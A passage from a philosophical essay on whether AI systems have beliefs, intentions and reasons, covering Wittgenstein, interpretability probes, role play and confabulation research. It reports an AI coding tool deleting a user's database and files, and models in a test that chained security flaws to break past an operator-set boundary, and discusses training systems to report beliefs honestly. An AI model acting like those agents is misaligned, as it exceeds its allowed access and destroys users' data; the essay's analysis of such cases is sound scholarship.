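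Grzankowski and colleagues answer this version better by pointing out that the critic must show both that the two explanations compete and that his is better. Malcolm asked whether neural and psychological explanations of people compete, and they turned out to be compatible if what a person wants depends on their brain. A model's reasoning might likewise depend on its computations. Predicting the next word can be a task in logic, as with "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", or in arithmetic, as with "2 + 2 =". A system could learn to do such tasks by reasoning or by some cruder method, and it would be predicting the next word either way.

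Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare training to natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants but led human beings to keep track of the truth about many things. A training process that rewards only good predictions may similarly produce a system that keeps track of what is true, because this helps it to predict.

"It has mistaken this puzzle for a more familiar one" is a better explanation than "it predicts the next word", because it implies that the model will do better if we point out the difference. "It predicts the next word" is true whatever the model writes, so we cannot use it to predict what the model will write. The fact that a model predicts words therefore does not by itself overturn an attribution, though a discovery about how it predicts them might, as in the case of the stored answer to the puzzle about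 the race.

### Failure on altered tasks

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Cappelen and Dever describe a version in which the boat is large enough for everything. ChatGPT still gave a complicated series of crossings, as if it had answered the original puzzle from memory. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that the puzzle was familiar, it put everything in the boat and crossed once. They also discuss a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33 per cent when the questions gave the mother's name and asked for her child.

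Cappelen and Dever's main reply is that we attribute beliefs to eight-year-olds, who contradict themselves, make things up and answer questions nobody asked. People also recall some facts more easily in one direction than in the other. Any standard for having a mind must be one that people meet, so occasional failure proves little. Most of the examples of AI failures also come from models of several years ago, and an argument that relies on a list of failures gets weaker as developers fix them. They note that an early model almost never produced a correct plan for rearranging blocks, while its successor had little trouble with simple cases.

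A failure can also have a cause unrelated to the ability in question. Some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word in three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the separate letters. They compare this to a problem of perception rather than thought. Here a fact about inner workings gives us a reason to keep an attribution, much as learning that a child could not see the blackboard keeps us from concluding that he cannot count.

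But some failures do overturn attributions. Grzankowski recalls Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators questioned him with and without an audience, with blinkers on and off, and with different questioners, and found that he succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer. He was responding to tiny, unintended movements by the people around him. His failures were evidence that he wasn't doing arithmetic, because they depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, which would matter to an animal watching someone's face but is irrelevant to working out a sum.

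If a language model fails whenever a puzzle resembles a famous one, but succeeds on equally difficult puzzles that don't, we have reason to think it was recalling the famous solution. If a reminder to read carefully removes the failures, this suggests haste more than inability. Grzankowski and colleagues add that testers need tasks the model has not encountered in training, and that it is hard to say how new a task must be. If a tester only changes the characters' names in a familiar story, the model may still be relying on memory.

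The investigators of Clever Hans overturned an attribution without examining his brain. They still discovered something about how he produced his answers, and they could have discovered it only by varying the conditions.

### Learning the expressions from text

Another argument concerns where a language model's words come from. Sincere statements of belief and complaints of pain are among the criteria for applying mental predicates. Because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text in which people say such things, a model will produce the same expressions whether or not it has the beliefs and feelings that usually go with them, somewhat as an actor complains of a headache because the line is in his script.

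Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, illustrated a version of this argument with an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. Because it has never seen a coconut, Bender and Koller think its signals about coconuts mean nothing to it. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can talk about Plato, or about mountains they have never visited, because other people's words connect them with these things. They think human writing connects a model with the world in the same way. But this reply concerns what a model's words refer to. A parrot may have learned to say "Plato" from people who were talking about Plato, but it does not follow that the parrot has views about him.

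Wittgenstein's account of how children learn to speak is a better reply. He says that adults first teach a child language by training, not explanation. They train him to say "I'm in pain", "I promise" and "I'm sorry" before he understands much about what a promise or an apology involves. Nobody concludes that an adult's apologies are mere reproduction because he was trained to make them. We therefore have no reason to think that a speaker does not mean an expression just because he learned it by training.

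However, the adults taught the child to say "I'm in pain" *when he was hurt*, and the words took the place of his crying. A model had no crying for the words to replace, and learned them from sentences by and about other people. The argument from training is therefore strong for pain. Training on those sentences explains why a model would write that it was in pain even if nothing had hurt it, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such an explanation can compete with taking reports of experience at face value.

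The argument is much weaker for beliefs about ordinary facts. If a model writes that Madrid is the capital of Spain because it learned this from reliable texts, that explanation is compatible with saying that it knows this. A pupil who learned it from a textbook gives the same answer for the same reason. We judge whether the pupil has understood by what else he can do, such as finding Madrid on a map or saying where the Spanish parliament meets. The same test applies to the model, though it may lack some abilities that we take for granted in the pupil.

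### What researchers have found inside

Grzankowski argues that behaviour alone is not enough to show that a language model is intelligent. We can use the same tests for adults, children and crows because we know from biology that their brains are similar in many ways, which supports the inference that similar behaviour has similar causes. Microsoft researchers applied tests of this kind to GPT-4 and saw "sparks" of general intelligence, but Grzankowski thinks they lacked such supporting evidence about GPT-4. He proposes that researchers look for the processes that produce a model's answers.

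His first example concerns GPT-2 Small, an early model with around 117 million parameters. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary" as the recipient. Researchers identified a group of components that finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Grzankowski thinks this looks like mechanical pattern matching rather than competence with the verb "give". Someone who understood the sentence would choose "Mary" because people do not usually give things to themselves.

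His second example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves such as "E3", with no information about the board. They then trained a *probe*, a separate, simpler program, to read the state of the board from the network's activations. The probe could identify which squares were occupied and by which player. When the researchers altered the activations to match a board with one piece changed, the network predicted moves that would be legal on that board, which showed that it was using this information to make its predictions.

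Grzankowski interprets this using the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that an inner state represents something if it varies with that thing and the system came to use the state because of this variation. For example, an animal's inner state may represent fruit because the state occurs when fruit is near and the animal learned to reach for food when it occurs. Training could give a network representations in the same way.

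### Looking for beliefs and intentions

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for an inner representation to count as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate about matters on which we expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and everything else. And the model must use it to produce its output.

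An earlier study by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why accuracy is not enough. Other researchers had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and the probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

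Later work has been more encouraging. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) report evidence that large models represent truth in a way that generalises to new topics. According to one group, a model's activations vary along two directions, one for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Friedman and Duede conclude there is still no consensus on whether such models have beliefs.

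David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to describe an AI system by its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Ideally, it would keep a log of these attitudes as the system works. Crane could have learned from such a log whether the coding tool believed, when it deleted his database, that the volume held only test data.

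Research from 2025 on how Claude writes rhyming couplets bears on whether it has intentions. The researchers replaced parts of the model with components that had nearly the same inputs and outputs but were easier to interpret, then traced how features of the computation influenced one another. They found features that represented possible rhyme words and affected the earlier part of the line. The philosopher Williams, whose analysis Friedman and Duede discuss, finds evidence that such features can represent words at least ten tokens ahead (a token is a word or part of one). But Williams doubts that they are human-like intentions, because "cat" may continue to influence the line even when the model is going to end it on "hat", whereas a person who has formed an intention normally stops considering the alternatives. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people often keep a backup plan in mind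 and act in ways that leave it open.

### Where the standard comes from

Researchers who disagree about "hat" and "cat" can agree on every detail of the computation, because their disagreement is about what people do when they intend something. Friedman and Duede argue that interpretability depends on behaviour in this way quite generally. They consider the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for some purpose. For example, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole defence on that basis without believing it. Belief and acceptance can both guide what someone does across many subjects, and both can be reasonably coherent. We tell them apart by seeing whether the barrister takes her client's innocence for granted in other situations, such as when she decides whether to lend him money. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make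 this distinction.

They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish's brains respond to signals that affect the whole body. When they later watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much more local signals, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that finding an inner representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. They imagine a speaker who forms sentences using rough shortcuts, while a separate part of her brain occasionally corrects them using the rules of grammar. A researcher who examined her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts, but she would still be following the rules. This could be true even if other people did the correcting. So Claude may be reasoning when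 it solves the puzzle about the race, even if researchers find no step-by-step logic inside it.

Cappelen and Dever argue that an inner finding is not sufficient. They discuss researchers who look for the image that most strongly activates one part of a network. The researchers see a dog's snout in the image and conclude that this part detects snouts. But the researchers are recognising the snout themselves, and something else must make the image one *of* a snout for the network. Cappelen and Dever add that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever we thought about Aristotle, we would not therefore be thinking about Argentina.

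This is a fair warning against labelling whatever a probe finds, but the Othello researchers also changed the network's activations and correctly predicted how its moves would change. The argument about the speaker shows only that researchers may look in the wrong place or at the wrong time. An explanation of how her shortcuts came to follow the rules would still have to describe the part of her brain, or the people, that had corrected them. Cappelen and Dever also need inner findings to matter, because they challenge sceptics to name something that language models lack. A sceptic could hardly do so if nothing found inside a model could ever count against its having a mind.

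Researchers' findings about inner workings can sometimes correct a judgement based on behaviour, even though the researchers take their standard from behaviour. Engineers tested the first breathalysers on people who were known to have been drinking, yet a breathalyser can show that a driver who speaks clearly and walks in a straight line is over the limit. If it gave that result for everyone who had drunk only water, we would reject the device, not the evidence of what they drank. Similarly, a probe for belief could show that a model did not believe one of its statements, provided that the probe agreed with the model's behaviour in most cases where the behaviour was clear.

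### Training a system to report its beliefs

A theorem by Friedl, Ward and colleagues might seem to show that behaviour cannot reveal what an AI system believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), they consider developers who want to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers cannot observe. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these but have no measurement of sunshine.

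Training might produce a system that reports its own best estimate of the sunshine, or one that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, the two systems give the same answers and receive the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

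The proof relies on several assumptions. Friedl and colleagues represent both the environment and the system's beliefs as causal models, which specify what influences what and with what probability. They assume that the system acts optimally however the environment changes, and that the training method does not favour one such system over another. They also assume that the feedback does not depend directly on anything the developers cannot observe.

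The theorem assumes that the system has beliefs, so it cannot help us decide whether any AI system has them. It also does not show that the difference between the two systems is hidden from every observer. Suppose smoke covers the sun on a warm, dry day, and the systems can infer this from the measurements but the developers cannot. The honest system will say there is no sunshine, while the other will say what the developers expect. Anyone who later learned about the smoke could tell the two apart by their answers. Developers may not want to wait for such a day, which gives them a practical reason to look inside the systems, though the theorem does not show that this would succeed.

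### The hidden operator

If a company sold a chatbot that gave good tax advice, and a journalist discovered that accountants were typing the replies, customers would stop saying that the program understood their questions. They would not need a theory of understanding to do so, and the replies would be as good as before. Teachers know a simpler case, in which a pupil gives the right answers because a friend is whispering them.

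Defenders of the grammatical view can accept that such discoveries are defeaters. They have always held that circumstances can cancel the support that criteria give, and these may include a cable to an office or a table in a computer's memory. On their account, Block's machine doesn't understand because its programmers did the answering when they composed every reply in advance. This explanation doesn't assume that understanding consists in some process that the machine lacks.

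A functionalist will ask about a table that nobody composed and that arose by an enormous coincidence. No one else did the answering, but many people would still deny that the machine understood anything. Defenders of the grammatical view could say that our words have no settled use for such a remote possibility, or they could accept that looking up every reply in a table is not a way of understanding, whoever made the table. The second answer is more natural, but it concedes something to claim (c), because it means that some processes rule out understanding, although understanding still does not consist in any particular process.

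The concession is limited, because most facts about a language model's computations don't count against an attribution the way the discovery of a table does. Suppose an AI agent reports "I have checked the backups", and an engineer finds that the developers' software adds this sentence to every report, whatever the agent has done. The sentence gives us no reason to think that the agent believes the backups are safe. If the engineer finds only that the agent produced the sentence by multiplying matrices, that is no reason to discount the report, because the agent would have produced "The backups are missing" in the same way.

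## Whether an AI system is a possible subject of belief and intention

An engineer who disregards the automatic report about the backups may still think that the agent is the sort of thing that could have believed they were safe. Some philosophers argue that no AI system is, because "believes" and "intends" apply only to certain kinds of subject, as "married" applies to people but not to numbers. If they are right, good behaviour cannot support attributing beliefs or intentions to an AI system, and rejecting the attribution requires no discovery about the system's inner workings.

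### Wittgenstein on machines and living things

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine can have toothache. He expects his readers to say that it can't, and argues that they must mean it is logically impossible, since they are hardly reporting that no machine has ever had toothache. Later in the book he makes a similar point about thinking. The sentence "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as if we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. He contrasts this with asking, a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas, which an engineer could have answered by building one. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, suggest that Wittgenstein was more concerned with understanding why the sentence strikes us as absurd than with ruling machines out.

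The *Investigations* is less dismissive. According to section 281, we can attribute sensations, sight, blindness or consciousness only to a living human being and to "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". In section 359 Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and replies by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it surely comes as close as possible to being one. When an objector protests that a machine surely cannot think, Wittgenstein asks whether this is an empirical statement, and remarks that we describe only human beings and things like them as thinking. He adds that we also describe dolls this way, and perhaps even ghosts.

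In section 284 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. This is hard to do, and he says we might as well attribute sensations to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, the difficulty vanishes and pain seems "able to get a foothold". He considers the objection that so great a difference cannot come merely from the way living things move, and answers that here a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality.

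### Excluded by grammar, or more and less alike

Readers disagree about what these passages imply for AI. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two camps antagonists and compatibilists. Antagonists use Wittgenstein's work against AI. One of their arguments, which Penco takes from Casey, is that we may say "thinks" only of human beings and of what is sufficiently like them, and that machines are not sufficiently like them. Casey thought that a premise was missing. For grammar to exclude machines, the argument needs the premise that they *could never* be sufficiently like human beings. This seems hard to establish from the meanings of words, because "sufficiently like" is vague and engineers keep changing what machines can do.

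Compatibilists think that likeness in behaviour decides the matter, and that this likeness can come in degrees. *Artificial Forms of Life* (Sunday Grève 2023) concludes that for Wittgenstein it makes sense to say that a machine thinks, and that what this means depends on how closely the machine resembles a human being. The wording of section 281 supports this view to some extent, since a thing can behave like a living human being without being alive. But the remark about dolls shows that a sentence can have a use without being literally true. A child can say that her doll is thinking without having discovered anything about the doll. Wittgenstein calls similar talk of a doll's pain a secondary use, which depends on how we talk about people.

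Before today's language models existed, Livengood and Sytsma ran a small online survey asking native English speakers whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think. Of those asked about a *machine*, 26 per cent said yes, compared with 36 per cent for a *computer* and 48 per cent for a *robot*. Only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. Most people said no whichever word was used, and nearly everyone agreed that computers and robots are machines. If speakers had a firm rule that excludes machines, we would expect them to apply it whatever the machine was called. Their answers varied too much with the noun for the rule to be settled, which fits Hertzberg's view of criteria better than Hacker's.

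### The dog at the wrong tree

Animals are the oldest case of extending mental predicates beyond human beings. Malcolm tells a story about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak (quoted in a summary of Davidson's essay "Rational Animals" on the website Notes from the Wired). At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, and he rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak."

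Davidson denied that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. One of his reasons was that having one belief requires having many others. There seems to be no way to choose between saying that the dog thinks the cat is up an oak and saying that he thinks it is up the oldest tree in sight, because he lacks the further beliefs about trees that would make one description right. Davidson also argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that only creatures who talk to one another can understand this.

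Malcolm distinguished thinking something from having a thought. We say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but we would not say that the thought has just occurred to him. Davidson's argument may show that the dog does not have thoughts in this more demanding sense, but it is less convincing about belief. If the cat jumps down from the maple, the dog will leave the oak and run after it, correcting his mistake without needing the idea of a mistake. We cannot say exactly how he thinks of the tree, but this shows only that attributions to dogs are less precise than attributions to people. Wittgenstein similarly notes that we say a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow.

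Anscombe treats intention in the same way. If someone asks why a cat is crouching and slinking along, we answer that it is stalking a bird, and point out that its eye is fixed on the bird. We say this although the cat cannot express an intention or any knowledge of what it is doing. Her question "Why?" therefore applies to animals, but people have to answer it for them.

These cases show that neither belief nor intention requires language, at least in the ordinary use of the words, but they don't show that language is enough. Malcolm's dog has no language, and people found it natural to extend "thinks" to him because he chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up a tree. A language model that only converses can produce sentences about cats and trees, but it can't do any of these things.

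### Form of life

Those who exclude language models often say that they do not share our *form of life*. Wittgenstein used the expression only a few times and never defined it. He writes that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life, and that speaking is part of an activity. His examples include giving orders, guessing riddles, telling jokes, thanking and praying, and he says that such things are as much a part of our natural history as walking, eating and playing. Commentators dispute whether the notion is mainly biological or social. Sunday Grève takes a form of life to be a pattern of activity, which includes what happens before and after any particular act.

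The pattern matters because the same behaviour can be different things in different surroundings. Wittgenstein says that a dog could perhaps be trained to howl as if in pain when nothing hurt it, but that this would not be real pretence, because the right surroundings would be missing. The dog has no history of deceiving anyone and nothing to gain from being pitied. Wittgenstein also imagines a man hoping that a friend will bring him some money. If we moved one minute of this man's life to a world without money, what happened in that minute would not be the hope that a friend will bring him money.

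Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, applied this idea to AI. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob understands that Alice is asking a question and has some idea of what she wants to know. He could check a map or argue with her about the answer. He learned to talk among people with whom he shared a world, and he can settle disagreements with them by looking at that world. According to Shanahan, none of this is true of BOT, so it does not "really" believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

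Shanahan's use of "really" raised the question of whether we still want to use the word "belief" once we know more about the system. It did not imply a hidden fact about belief. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he had never meant to say that such systems cannot have beliefs. In the scene he regards as the word's original home, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks in and reports back. A system that only converses can't do this. But talk of belief needs fewer qualifications as developers add abilities, such as taking in images, fetching web pages, running code, and finally controlling a robot or an avatar.

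In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that no added ability will make an AI system a possible subject of belief and intention. He describes conversation with a language model as a new kind of language game in which only one side is subject to rules. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when someone acts on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. A model's output can be wrong, but in Fenoglio's view the model has not made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything. He says that occupying a position among people who hold one another to account is not a capacity, so no test of behaviour could detect it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a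 position.

Fenoglio's account explains well why a customer who loses money through a chatbot's bad advice complains to the company, but it explains less about belief. The dog under the oak has no standing among those who give and ask for reasons, and if he bites the postman, his owner pays. We still say that he thought the cat was up the tree, and that he was going for the postman's leg. Being answerable for what one says may be necessary for promising and for asserting in the full sense. If it were also necessary for believing and intending, Malcolm and Anscombe would be wrong about animals.

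People don't supply every correction, either. When an AI agent runs a program it wrote and gets an error message, it may change the program before anyone has looked at it. Fenoglio can reply that people designed the test and decided what counts as passing. But adults also decide what counts as a correct sum, and a pupil who checks her answer and changes it has still corrected her own mistake.

### Whether machines could come to share it

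Sunday Grève accepts that having a human kind of mind requires sharing the human form of life, but argues that a machine could share it. He imagines a history in which humanoid robots have always lived alongside human beings. Their bodies are so like ours that nobody notices a difference for thousands of years, until someone discovers that half the population have silicon in their heads. Neither group would have good reason to conclude that the other had never been intelligent or conscious, because their words for these things had always applied to both. Sunday Grève adds that our own words developed in much the same way, when people knew almost nothing about brains. If your best friend's head opened at dinner and revealed wires, and she calmly began to explain, you would not conclude that she had never had a thought.

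He is replying to philosophers such as Thomas Fuchs, who holds that only living beings think or feel, and that robots therefore cannot belong to our form of life. The story is persuasive against the claim that grammar excludes machines, but it does not prove that a machine could have a mind, because people can use a word for centuries without knowing what would show that they had misapplied it. People called things gold long before anyone knew about atoms, and some of those things were not gold. Whether "believes" is like "gold" in this respect depends on how deep the concept of belief is, in Shevlin's sense. Sunday Grève allows that we might discover that human mindedness requires life or a brain, but adds that a suitable machine might turn out to be alive or to use a brain.

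His robots sweat, sleep, get drunk and go through puberty. He sets the standard this high because he is asking what it would take to have a mind just like ours. He thinks no other animal meets it, since a dog's fear resembles human fear without being a simpler version of it. But we still call it fear, and by the same reasoning, an AI system might have something that resembles human belief closely enough for us to call it belief, even if it never shared our form of life.

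*Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality*, a 2024 manuscript, questions whether a subject of belief needs a body. We readily work out what people believe when we know them only from online messages. The manuscript acknowledges that we may do so only because we assume they have bodies and lives like ours. This assumption does seem to matter, as it did for customers who believed a program was answering their tax questions.

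Shanahan's example of the pot suggests a better reason for thinking that a human-like body is unnecessary. The important point is that someone finds out how things are and adjusts what she says, and her legs are only her means of getting to the pot. If a user asks an AI agent whether a folder contains a certain file, the agent can open the folder and look. If the file isn't there, it can say so and search elsewhere. The coding tool that deleted 48,218 original files could be wrong about its environment in a way that BOT could not. A body can also make little difference. Shanahan describes SayCan, a robot in which a language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, while a separate component judged whether they were possible. He advises as much caution about this robot's beliefs as about a chatbot's, because its use of language was so limited.

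### Which thing would have the belief

After his remarks on machines, Wittgenstein imagines someone saying that a chair is thinking to itself. He asks where it does this, and how its talking to itself would differ from the chair beside it doing so. These questions hardly arise with people, because one living body does the talking, remembers what it said and takes the blame. In the PocketOS deletion, there are several candidates for the subject of any belief or intention.

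One candidate is the model itself, which is a set of weights. Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to the weights, since they do nothing until someone builds a larger system around them. Bennett and Hacker made a similar objection to attributing beliefs to brains. Claude Opus 4.6 was also running in many other conversations while the tool deleted Crane's database. If the weights believed that the volume held only test data, it is hard to see why they didn't believe it in those conversations too.

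Customers usually name the product, saying that ChatGPT told them something or that Cursor deleted their files. A product lasts longer than a conversation, and a company is answerable for it. But it tells different users different things, and its makers can replace the model inside it overnight without changing its name. A belief attributed to the product may therefore explain very little about what it does next.

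A single conversation, or a single run of an agent, is a more promising candidate because it has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far, and these affect what it does next. The 2024 manuscript suggests treating each chat as a separate agent, and perhaps giving it a name. David Chalmers, who has asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model, also favours something narrower than the model, an instance that lasts through the conversation even if several computers take turns running it. On this view, if anything at PocketOS believed that the volume held test data, it was the run. The drawback is that such a subject may cease to exist before anyone can ask it to do what it said it would.

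Another possibility is that the belief belongs to a character. In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a conversational system as playing a role. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a language model can answer "yes" and "no" without having settled on one. If the user asks for the solution and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. It has been playing the part of someone who has an object in mind. In his 2024 article, Shanahan says that thinking in terms of role play lets us use everyday psychological words for such systems "with a degree of impunity". We can say what the character believes, as we can say what Hamlet believes.

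This description fits the game and a model that claims to remember its childhood, but it is less satisfactory when the character does something. An actor who stabs Polonius on stage hurts no one and has beliefs of his own outside the role, whereas the coding tool deleted a real database. If we say that the tool was only playing an assistant who believed the data were unimportant, we must still explain why the data are gone, and the only belief we can cite is the assistant's. When a swindler plays a doctor, his own wish for money explains the prescriptions he writes. Unless we can find some further aim behind the model's performance, we can explain its actions only by the role. The belief is then just as useful for explaining them when we attribute it to a character, though a different prompt might have produced a different character.

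### Memory, consistency and initiative

*Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality* starts from the ordinary use of words such as "believes", "intends" and "fears", and asks what ChatGPT would have to do for us to apply them to it. The version examined ran on GPT-4. When asked about its greatest fear, ChatGPT replied that it had no feelings. A customised version, instructed to act as a conscious AI, said it longed to understand human emotion, but after a few more questions it said that its desires were a device for making conversation. The manuscript counts this as a failure and attributes it to the developers' restrictions, but staying in character would have shown only that ChatGPT could play a role.

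Its other objections are more serious. When someone acts against a belief he has stated, we ask him to explain, and we expect to hear that he changed his mind or had a stronger reason. ChatGPT often lost track of rules the user had set at the beginning of a conversation, and it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. It produced text only when someone wrote to it first, and it did not act on principles of its own. People blamed its programmers rather than the program for what it said.

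By 2026 developers had closed some of these gaps. Fenoglio describes agents as language models inside software that prompts them repeatedly, stores information for later and lets them use tools. Such an agent can work for a long time without a new message from its user and can consult notes it made the day before. Storing its memory in a file is no objection to attributing plans to it, because a person with a poor memory who relies on a diary can still have plans for next week. Stored notes make lasting views possible but do not guarantee them. The agent also has to act on its notes and change them for a reason, and its operator can edit the file or pass it to a different model. The agent's initiative is also limited, because it normally starts work when someone has given it a task or a schedule.

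When an agent does damage, customers, courts and journalists still hold the company accountable rather than the agent, as Fenoglio says. The manuscript compares this with how we gradually shift blame from parents to their teenage children. The comparison is helpful, but we attribute beliefs and intentions to children long before we hold them responsible for what they do. Memory and consistency therefore matter more than accountability in deciding whether an agent has beliefs, and agents have improved on both.

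### Borrowed goals

Even an agent with a good memory may seem to have no goals except those of the people who made it. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa considers software that monitors its users' mental health. The software may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and may advise a user to seek help when the evidence is unclear. But its designers chose the aim of helping people and decided whether it should err on the side of caution. Any goals that a system set for itself would be sub-goals of what its designers wanted. Popa contrasts this with animals, which have goals that no one gave them, such as survival. Artificial creatures might one day reproduce, but they would do so to serve the aims of a research project.

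Popa allows AI systems a minimal kind of agency, and her main claim is that people remain responsible for what the systems do. Showing that AI systems have no intentions would take a stronger argument. The ordinary workman at Anscombe's pump is filling the tank because his employer wants it full, and he still fills it intentionally. He accepted the job for his own reasons, such as wages and food, but he did not choose to need food. The 2024 manuscript suggests that natural selection could count as our programmer, since it gave us hunger and a preference for rich food. The comparison is imperfect, because software companies have aims they could pass on and natural selection has none, but it still shows that a creature can have intentions without having chosen its most basic goals.

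In July 2026, models in a test at OpenAI pursued a narrow benchmark objective by combining security flaws in ways that nobody had foreseen, and went beyond the boundary their operators had set. Fenoglio comments that they adopted no goal of their own and merely reached the given one by an unspecified path. This may be true of the final goal, but in Anscombe's account a person intends the means he chooses as well as the end. If the models acted intentionally at all, they intended to break through the boundary as a means, and they cannot have borrowed that intention from their makers, who did not have it.

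## Whether an AI system's answers to "why?" give its reasons

If the models that broke through OpenAI's boundary did so intentionally, someone could ask them why, and they would answer. A language model can explain anything it has done, and the explanation usually sounds sensible because the model learned from many explanations that people wrote. It is harder to say what would make the explanation a statement of the model's reason and not just a plausible story. The same difficulty arises for people, and psychologists were studying it long before language models existed.

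### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but when the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When he asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

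In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make the students think of "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students replied that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. They could remember nearly all the word pairs, but almost never gave one as a reason.

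Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, whose subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even when questioned persistently, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some subjects had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord. This helped nobody, but all of those subjects said it was what had helped them.

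Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their choices but rely on common ideas about what causes what, and so are right only when the real cause is obvious. If so, a bystander should be able to give the same explanations. This happened when students read an extract from a novel and said how a certain passage had affected its emotional impact. Students whose copies lacked the passage predicted almost exactly the effect the others reported, though the passage had no detectable effect.

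These studies do not show how often people are wrong about themselves in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) describe a way to catch people giving false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13 per cent of the 354 trials. Counting everyone who later said they had noticed, people detected no more than 26 per cent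 of the swaps.

People's explanations for swapped photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for photographs they had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the woman they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others mentioned something true only of their original choice, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the words people used in swapped and unswapped trials and found very few differences. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, made similar swaps with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of them.

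*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) suggests that people readily answer "why?" because they feel obliged to be able to explain their attitudes by their reasons, and want to have met this obligation. Training is enough to make a language model answer, even if it has no such wish.

### The reason for a choice and a person's reason

On the causal reading of these experiments, someone who says why she chose the stockings is making a claim about what caused her choice, and she is mistaken because the cause was the stockings' position.

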